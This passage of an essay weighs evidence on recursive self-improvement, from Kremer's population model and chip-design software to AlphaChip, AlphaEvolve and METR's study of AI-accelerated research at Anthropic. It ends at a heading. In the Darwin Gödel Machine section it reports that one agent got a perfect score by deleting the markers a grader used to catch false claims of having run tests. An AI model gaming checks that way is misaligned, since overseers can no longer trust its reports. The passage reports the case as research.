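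This exchange was mostly about whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else, not how fast the world as a whole can advance. Hanson notes that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas farming and industry produced much less inequality among competitors, mainly because information leaked more easily. Toolmaking followed the later pattern. Maudslay patented few of his inventions, and his workers took his methods to other shops. Yudkowsky accepts that Engelbart's mouse spread across the world, though as part of ordinary economic growth. So an economy can speed up without any one firm taking it over.

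### Chollet's argument that the loop is old

François Chollet regards self-improving systems as common and counts civilisation as a whole among them. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. People have long used these tools to make better ones, so he expects better artificial brains to fit into the existing loop without changing its character. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes several of his other examples. Better manufacturing robots can build better manufacturing robots, and a larger empire has more soldiers to expand with. Chollet thinks such systems usually make linear progress, or speed up for a while and then level off, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks.

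Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, draws his main evidence from science. He cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than in the previous half-century. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he estimates that algorithms overall were only a few times better. He argues that scientists need exponentially more resources to keep making steady progress, because the first people in a field make the easiest important discoveries.

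Chollet illustrates this with a simulation of a field that contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random value and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort to spend, and choose the most valuable set of discoveries that their effort allows. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but a true exponential falls by the same percentage each time, and these figures fall by 61% and then by 21%, so the simulation supports diminishing returns better than it supports an exponential decline.

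Chollet then applies the curve to a self-improving AI. In his second model, each discovery speeds up the AI's research but is worth only a fixed fraction of the previous one. If that fraction is a half, all the discoveries together can never be worth more than twice the first. The AI's speed therefore levels off, while its discoveries go on shrinking. This result depends on the assumption about how discoveries shrink, which Chollet admits he had not tested against data. He also allows that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough large discoveries to make, and this early period could matter most to a forecaster.

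Yudkowsky replies that world output has grown exponentially over almost any period, which requires people either to keep expanding every necessary input or to find ways around shortages. He broadly agrees that recent science has advanced linearly, but he blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, since every new person has to learn from the beginning instead of copying knowledge directly from someone else's brain. He also objects to treating all feedback loops alike. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop too, and the existence of slower loops before it does not make it safe.

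Chollet and Yudkowsky are measuring different things. Exponential growth in world output refutes Chollet's general claim that recursively improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but not his claim about science. Output can grow exponentially while each discovery takes more and more work, as long as the supply of researchers and equipment keeps growing too. In AI Podcast's interview clip *François Chollet*, Chollet says that recursive improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving until something else becomes the bottleneck. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about how soon the next bottleneck arrives and how hard it is to get past.

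As a rough illustration of his view, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast but still have to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might become about 50 times as fast. Even by his guess, bottlenecks would absorb most of the gain in thinking speed.

### When more people meant more ideas

Chollet's "steady progress" describes at most the last century or two. The economist Michael Kremer looked much further back in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993) and found that population growth had sped up.

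The simplest version of his model has three steps.

1. Everyone has the same chance of thinking of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
3. Population grows until the average person is back at subsistence level, so it keeps pace with technology.

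Together these steps make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. If P is population and c is a constant, then

dP/dt = cP²

This is the growth equation with r = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Unlike in Jones's equation, ideas never become harder to find. But even if they did, growth could still accelerate, as long as each idea supported enough extra people.

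The record roughly fits this pattern. In the estimates Kremer used, population grew by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the start of the common era. Between 1650 and 1900 it grew by about 0.4% a year, and by the 1960s the rate had reached about 2%.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time they came back into contact. They had by about 1500, when Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

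Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same acceleration as a series of jumps between "modes," each with a roughly constant growth rate. In his account, world output doubled about every 225,000 years among hunters, about every 900 years among farmers, and about every 15 years under industry at its mid-twentieth-century pace. Growth became about 250 times as fast with the shift to farming, and about 60 times as fast again with the shift to industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

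Although Hanson doubts UberTool, he thinks a new growth mode could transform the world economy. He expects many competitors to share in it.

### The link that broke

Kremer's loop depends on better technology leading to more people. That link weakened as countries grew richer and families chose to have fewer children, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. World population reached one billion in about 1804. It doubled in about 123 years, to two billion in 1927, and again in 47 years, to four billion in 1974. By Kremer's rule the next doubling should have taken about 24 years, but it took 48, and the population reached eight billion in 2022. Annual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

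In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve of this accelerating kind for world population in *Science*. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They did not expect the population to become infinite, and their curve illustrates Ord's point that something missing from such an equation must take over before the curve reaches that point.

The number of researchers kept growing rapidly after population growth slowed, because countries put a larger share of their people into research. This share cannot rise forever. Even with more researchers, income per head in the United States has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, without the acceleration that Kremer's simple model would imply. Part of the reason may be a fall in research productivity, which Bloom and colleagues measured in computer chips and other fields.

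The long record is nevertheless strong evidence that growth sped up at some point. About four million people were alive in 10,000 BC. At 1% growth a year, the population would have reached eight billion in under 800 years. Even large errors in the ancient figures could not make early growth resemble modern growth.

How growth sped up is much less certain. Historians have no censuses for most of the period and reconstruct early populations from scattered clues, so nobody can say confidently whether growth rose smoothly, jumped twice or stayed slow until a single break at the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's series is not an independent check on Kremer's, because it uses the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, which were based partly on Kremer's population figures. Hanson also infers the size of a third jump from only two. Kremer's natural experiment avoids some of these problems,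 but it covers only five regions, which differed in crops and animals as well as population.

Growth has also not accelerated in recent decades, when the data are best. World output now takes longer to double than it did in the mid-twentieth century. This fits Kremer's explanation, because by then new ideas no longer led to faster population growth. It also fits the view that the earlier acceleration was a one-off change.

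If Kremer is right about the cause, AI could once again let new ideas increase the number of researchers. An idea that reduced the computing power AI needs would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, much as a better plough once let the same field feed more people.

### The four questions applied to tools and the economy

Better machine tools do help the people who improve them, since toolmakers use them to make the next generation. Machine tools came to do most of the precise cutting but none of the design, so their share of the whole job depended on how much of it was cutting. For a few decades after 1800, each advance seems to have made others easier, helped by strong outside demand, and then progress slowed. Toolmakers also changed their tools specifically to make further improvements possible. Maudslay, for instance, chose his best screw to build a lathe that would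 cut better ones. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means only that people never deliberately improved the means of making technology. Machine tools don't refute the stricter reading, because none could design its successor or make its designer more intelligent.

How closely the economy matches recursive self-improvement depends on whether people count as part of the improver. People use food, machines and knowledge to produce the next round of all three. If the improver includes those people, the economy does all the work of improving itself, but if it includes only the tools, people still do the inventing. Each round appears to have made the next faster over thousands of years, but not in the past half-century. Some changes to the improver were deliberate, such as founding universities and research laboratories. But the acceleration Kremer describes depends on population growth, which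 was not a deliberate attempt to speed up invention.

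## Computers used to design chips

Chip design is the closest precedent for recursive self-improvement (RSI) among ordinary technologies, because chips run the software that does part of the intellectual work of designing their successors. Designers leave millions of choices about where to put each part of a chip to this software, which runs on chips that earlier versions of it helped to design. Toolmakers had to work out for themselves where each part of a new lathe should go.

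### What the software took over

Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, came out in 1971. It had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. By 2013, the largest chip in Intel's Core i7 range had over two billion transistors. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that human engineers could no longer design chips at that scale without computers.

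Engineers used to test a circuit by building it from separate parts. From the 1970s, simulation programs such as SPICE, from the University of California, Berkeley, calculated how the voltages and currents in a circuit would change over time, so engineers could find many faults before building anything.

Layout means deciding where each component goes and what path each wire takes. Long wires delay signals and use more power, so components that exchange signals should sit close together. But 20 blocks can fill 20 positions in more than two billion billion ways, and a real chip has far more than 20 components. Programs can't check every arrangement, so they use rules of thumb to search for a good one.

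Before logic synthesis spread in the late 1980s, engineers chose a circuit's logic gates themselves. These are small groups of transistors that perform elementary operations such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". With synthesis, engineers describe what data the circuit should hold and how that data should change at each tick of the clock, and a program picks the gates, much as a compiler translates source code into machine instructions.

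Verification checks that the design does what its engineers intended. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to try, so programs test a sample or prove mathematically that two versions of a design behave identically. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can rewire a finished chip. In 1994 a flaw in how Intel's Pentium processor divided numbers cost the company $475 million.

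### How much the software saved

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011), the chip industry's shared plan of the technical problems it expected to face, put the cost of designing the hardware of a typical chip for a portable consumer device at $25.7 million. Without the improvements in design methods between 1993 and 2009, it would have been about $7.7 billion, or 300 times as much. Ten years earlier, ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) had estimated about $15 million with design improvements and $342 million without them for a handheld device, a ratio of only 23.

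The $7.7 billion figure is based on a chip with 48.9 million gates. In 1990 a designer could complete about 4,000 gates a year, so the chip would have taken some 12,000 designer-years. By 2011 a designer could complete 1.2 million gates a year, which reduced the work to about 41 designer-years. Without the new methods, companies would have designed simpler chips, because none would have paid $7.7 billion for one like this.

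Software produced only part of the gain. Multiplying the roadmap's productivity estimates for each type of improvement gives a rough breakdown. Programs for layout, synthesis, modelling and verification made designers about five times as productive. Reusing blocks from earlier designs multiplied productivity by about 18. The remaining factor of a little over three came from training engineers to handle a block from start to finish and from filling chips with many identical processors. The division isn't clean, because reuse also depends on software to fit the old blocks together. The estimate also starts in 1990, so it leaves out the work that earlier programs had already saved.

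The underlying data are thin. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011), a trade report from a chip-design conference, said people there were questioning the roadmap's well-known cost chart because it reportedly relied on one company's figures for one design. The 2011 roadmap also mentions a Japanese estimate of designers' productivity in 1999 that was six to twelve times its own. The factor of 300 is best taken as a sign that the savings were very large.

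Even so, designers' productivity grew more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip. Productivity rose by about 31% a year from 1990 to 2011, while the number of transistors doubled about every two years. Over 20 years, those rates multiply output per designer by roughly 230 and transistors by a thousand, so a design team would have had to grow more than fourfold to use them all. The ITRS calls this the design productivity gap. It also describes verification as a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions". Software took over part of the work, but the chips it made possible created more work in another part.

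### Moore's law and the rising cost of a doubling

Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, is named after Gordon Moore, who first described the trend in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. If faster chips had sped up work on their successors enough, the doublings should have come closer and closer together, as they do in Solomonoff's model, but they did not. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

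Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that keeping up the doublings takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the 2017 working paper of the same title, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, using patents to estimate how much of the spending by conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, even if some of it bought equipment.

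Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. The economists treated progress as constant at 35% a year, the continuous growth rate that doubles a quantity every two years. Since effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

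The factor depends on which research spending is counted. Counting only the share of each company's research that matches its semiconductor patents lowers it to 8, and a broader measure raises it to 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since in 1971 it was three years old and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research.

The same method gave similar results in most of the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

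| Field and period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

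The crop figures include only research on seeds. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, productivity in cotton rises instead of falling. The heart disease figures measure research effort by the number of published clinical trials. If all publications are counted, productivity falls by a factor of 5 rather than 25.

### Objections to the measure

The most basic objection is to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, which they assume raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. *Must-Read*, a commentary from Equitable Growth, similarly calls it unsurprising that doubling an already enormous density takes more people than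 the first doubling did.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose to measure exponential growth because living standards depend on it. The percentage measure also suits the question of feedback, because whether progress accelerates depends on how much effort the next doubling takes, regardless of how many transistors it adds.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the factor of 18. They start from the narrower figure of 8 and halve it on the assumption that half of semiconductor research now concerns products such as solar cells and sensors. They then divide by four in case the most talented engineers have moved into software, and by two again in case ageing companies have become slower. On those assumptions, ideas would have become twice as easy to find. They present this as an exercise to show how fragile the estimate is, and they think it extremely unlikely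 that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues made the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that as few researchers worked on Moore's law in 2005 as in 1975.

Two studies of US companies cast doubt on the wider claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that companies now get more patents from a given amount of research, but their growth has slowed after accounting for patenting. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, which covers US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, found that the returns to research had risen sharply and that new technology seemed to become obsolete faster. Both results suggest that research effort can rise for reasons other than ideas running out, such as competitors overtaking one another's products sooner. But neither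 study measures the cost of doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and a patent today may be worth more or less than one from 1980.

### What faster computers could not speed up

Design software helps engineers use transistors, but Moore's law depends on making transistors smaller, which is a manufacturing problem. Computers help with manufacturing too. For example, light blurs the tiny patterns it prints on silicon, so engineers use simulations to distort the patterns in advance to compensate. But the printing still requires a physical machine. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light, took decades to develop and cost well over $100 million each. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them.

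Capital is another constraint. In the 1970s people complained when the price of a chip factory approached $10 million. According to TechInsights' *Design Costs too high?*, many single tools in a factory now cost more than that. A leading factory now costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build. Companies can borrow the money only if they expect enough customers for the chips, and faster design software does little to create customers.

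Making a chip takes weeks once a factory exists, while designing and verifying it takes months or years, so automating design could shorten a project considerably. If a chip needs 21 months of design and three months of manufacture, even instant design would make the project only eight times as fast. Transistors would also stay the same size until the factory improved.

People also have to decide which product to make, how much power it may use, and whether a feature belongs in hardware or software. The ITRS lists the unknown range of possible applications among the limits on design technology, along with the difficulty of the calculations. It also quotes a saying from consumer electronics that a system's usefulness grows only linearly while its number of transistors grows exponentially.

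### Did the loop fail, or was it never closed?

One reading of this history is that rising difficulty offset the gains from designing chips with better computers. Computers improved with every generation of chips, and the number of engineers grew greatly, yet each doubling took as long as the last. Chollet would expect this of a self-improving system, and it suggests that AI research could follow the same course.

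Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues that this history is not a case of recursive self-improvement, because the chips got faster but the brains of the engineers improving them did not. In 2001 he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law kept to the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil, answering on the spot, suggested that further progress might become harder at the same rate as machines became more intelligent. Yudkowsky found no reason to expect this, because in his view the speed of Moore's law should be "a function of the engineers".

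To show what closing it might do, Yudkowsky supposes that the researchers themselves run on the chips. Let y be the time the researchers experience and suppose that computer speed grows as eʸ, as it did when humans did the research. If the researchers' own speed rises with the computers, then

dy/dt = eʸ

and y reaches infinity after a finite time. As in Solomonoff's model, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a first doubling in 18 months gives a total of 36 months. Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast, since physical limits and slow equipment would intervene. He draws the weaker conclusion that faster researchers should produce a faster Moore's law. It would be a strange coincidence, he adds, if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI took over the research.

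Dividing the product's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort in Bloom's data gives a rough test of the two readings. As in the estimates for AI, a ratio above 1 would mean acceleration if the product did all the research. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, a ratio of about 5. Using only Intel's spending, which grew by 13.6% a year, the ratio is still about 2.6. Crop yields grew by only about 1.5% a year, so the ratio for research on corn seeds is about 0.2. Chips became harder to improve, but the difficulty rose far more slowly than the number of transistors. Over four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, while transistor counts grew about three-million-fold.

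This favours Yudkowsky's reading, but the ratio applies only if twice as many transistors can do twice as much research, and they may do much less. Yudkowsky himself cites chess, where exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in a program's rating. If research ability rises that slowly, the loop could fizzle out even though transistor counts grow exponentially.

The steady pace may also have been partly deliberate. Bloom and colleagues note that companies treated the doubling as a target, and Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. If so, the regular doublings are a poor guide to how difficulty changed from year to year. The long-run totals are more reliable, because no target or budget could have produced a three-million-fold improvement that physics did not allow.

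### AI that lays out chips

AI that designs chips should begin to close the loop if it stayed open because people did the thinking. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. It places one block at a time. Software scores the finished layout on the estimated length and crowding of its wires, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The system can be trained on old chips before it starts on a new one. Google reported that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who could need months.

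Google has used AlphaChip to help lay out several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains AI models, including later versions of its own software tools. Google reported in 2024 that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with wires 3.2% shorter than in the human layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip with wires 6.2% shorter.

Other chip researchers objected that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak competitors. The 2021 paper compared it mainly with human designers and an academic program called RePlAce. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the system that Google had not released. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they reported that a commercial program and simulated annealing generally did better. Simulated annealing is a much older method that makes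 random changes to a layout and accepts fewer and fewer bad ones as it proceeds. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, reached a similar conclusion in a review of the evidence.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team had not first trained the system on other chips, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested it on circuits from older manufacturing processes. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, kept it and added an addendum about the method.

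The complaint about practice is serious, because learning from earlier designs is the main advantage that Google claims for AlphaChip over simulated annealing. But the layouts of Google's own chips are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the most relevant comparison. Google's continued use of the system is good evidence that it is useful, though not that it beats the best alternative. Even by Google's figures, it improves only one stage of design, by a few percent.

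### AlphaEvolve and the size of the saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on code, including code that describes circuits. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores results. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each new version. It stores the best correct programs in a database, and the next proposals start from those. The system keeps some variety in the database so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

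In Google DeepMind's most widely quoted result, AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster on average. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. The change shortened the whole training run by only about 1%, which would be less than a day in a three-month run. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

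The saving is still worth a lot of money at Google's scale, and the work took days instead of months of engineers' time. Gemini models proposed the changes that made Gemini's training faster, so this is a real instance of the loop. But at 1% a round, halving the training time would take about 70 rounds, even if each new saving were as easy to find as the last.

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU by removing unnecessary bits, and Google's engineers confirmed that the new version was correct. According to Google DeepMind's paper, however, the ordinary synthesis software independently found the same improvement at a later stage. AlphaEvolve's change therefore did not make the chip better than it would otherwise have been.

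Work published in 2026 automates more of the design process but does less to improve the best chips. The encryption paper uses AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, which improves the software for an existing TPU and leaves the chip unchanged. The start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had designed a complete processor, including a factory-ready layout, in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The processor's speed was comparable to that of a cheap Intel laptop processor from about 2011. Verkor measured this speed in simulation, using a model of a manufacturing process that researchers built for teaching and research and no factory uses.

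That result is more relevant to the loop than a faster kernel, because the agent carried out every stage from a written description to a layout. But a simple processor is a familiar design with many published examples, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent could improve on a leading design team's work. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to pursue the full loop, in which AI designs the chips that train better AI.

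### The four questions applied to chip design

Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, so the products of chip design clearly become part of the system that designs the next chips. These computers also do a large share of the design work. A chip that would have taken 12,000 designer-years with 1990 methods took about 41 in 2011, although much of that saving came from reusing old designs. Software contributes much less to inventing new manufacturing processes. People still choose what to build and judge whether it is good enough, in AlphaEvolve's case by writing the evaluator.

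On balance, each round did not make the next easier or faster. Doublings took about as long in 2010 as in 1975 and needed many more researchers. But better tools let people design chips that nobody could have designed by hand, so progress would probably have slowed without them.

Engineers deliberately changed the improver, and an industry sells software for designing better chips. Premise 3 is therefore false on a loose reading. It is more clearly false here than for machine tools, because computers took over some of the reasoning as well as the cutting and measuring. On a strict reading, the premise holds for the decades of steady doublings, when no chip or program could redesign the minds of the people directing the work. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve weaken the premise even on the strict reading, since an AI system now helps improve the hardware and software that train its successors, but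 its measured contribution to each round has so far been small.

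## AI doing the work that improves AI

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, because it improved a single small program. Premise 1 is the much larger claim that AI can come to do the work that improves AI. Most of that work is thinking of a change, coding it, running an experiment and interpreting the result. By late 2026, AI systems were helping with much of this work at the largest laboratories, and one outside group had tried to measure how much this sped up research.

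### What sets the loop apart

The tools in earlier loops each did one kind of work. Maudslay's lathe cut better screws, but he had to work out how to use them. Layout software arranges millions of gates, but people decide which chip to build. A language model is much less specialised. The model that answers a customer's email can also read a research paper, find the bug in a training program or suggest the next experiment. AI research consists largely of such work, so a better model contributes directly to the kind of research that produced it.

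A laboratory can also run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Every copy starts with everything the model learned, whereas each apprentice in Maudslay's shop needed years to learn the trade. When a better model arrives, the laboratory can replace all the copies at once. Kremer's loop, in which ideas helped feed more people who then had more ideas, was much slower because the new people had to grow up.

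AI can also work on every stage of research, so its share of the work could in principle rise until little remained except running the experiments, but it has not got that far. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits some very promising directions to people's ability to "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see what works. In that example, Claude tried out ideas that people had come up with.

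### What stays the same

Copies of a model need chips to run on, so a laboratory with a fixed supply has to divide it between AI researchers and their experiments. If it doubles the number of AI researchers by taking chips away from experiments, each researcher has less than half as much computing power for testing ideas.

Experiments also take time. If a training run lasts three months, even a thousand AI researchers must wait three months for its result. They can run smaller experiments in the meantime, but some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones. Better AI software does not directly speed up chip factories either. Laboratories buy their chips from other companies, much as Hanson's imaginary UberTool would have.

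AI can take over some of the work of judging results. A program can check within seconds whether new code passes a test. But finding out whether a new training method will still help a model a hundred times as large is expensive, and people usually decide whether to spend the money. An AI can advise them, but the laboratory then needs a way to tell how good that advice is. This need for an outside signal is part of the reason Salvaggio asks whose "self" is improving.

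### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues applied the loop to one part of an AI system. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives it tools and instructions. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues tested the rewrites instead.

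The first agent could do little more than run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. A language model reads a record of a problem the agent failed to solve and suggests a change, which the agent makes to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

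After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in public software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had started to produce several solutions and choose the best one. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so an archive that kept only the current leaders might not have led to it. Woods and colleagues found something similar in Lenski's bacteria, where a line that was behind at first later took over.

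Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change to its descendants, and the gains tapered off sooner. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements. However, a single run took about two weeks and was expensive, so there are few runs to compare.

The underlying language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents all stayed the same, so the agents could improve only how they used the model. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same month, solved more than 70% of SWE-bench problems with a simple agent. The scores come from different samples of problems, but the gap suggests that 80 rounds of self-editing helped less than training a better model.

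Agents could also game the scoring. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

### How laboratories measure automated research

Commercial laboratories train their own models, so their loop includes the model itself, which Zhang and colleagues did not change. The laboratories use several measures of how much of the work of improving models AI now does.

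Code is the easiest part of this work to count. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

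Thomas Kwa of METR drew a stronger conclusion from it, calculating that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic (Kwa, 2026). For example, if code and all other work contribute equally to research and each can partly replace the other, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. But Kwa assumes a line of AI-written code is as useful as a line from before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

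Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude does from start to finish. According to Rodriguez, the share rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so this measure needs an outside check. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and concluded that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. That forecast rests on only a few months of data, and it is less likely to hold if the hardest tasks are automated last. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

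The largest estimates of productivity gains from AI come from employees' own reports. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain. If taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), this means the company would be as well off without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the analysis, thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

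By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times on average. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The estimates come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the company.

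In a May survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People can become much faster without producing much more value if they spend the time they save on less important tasks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the scores of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

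According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

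Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October.

METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

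METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it is very uncertain about this figure and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of METR's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

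METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

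His reason is plausible, but it means the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The estimate of 1.9 deserves more weight than the 80%, because outsiders can at least examine the released models' scores, while Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

### Did the pace really double?

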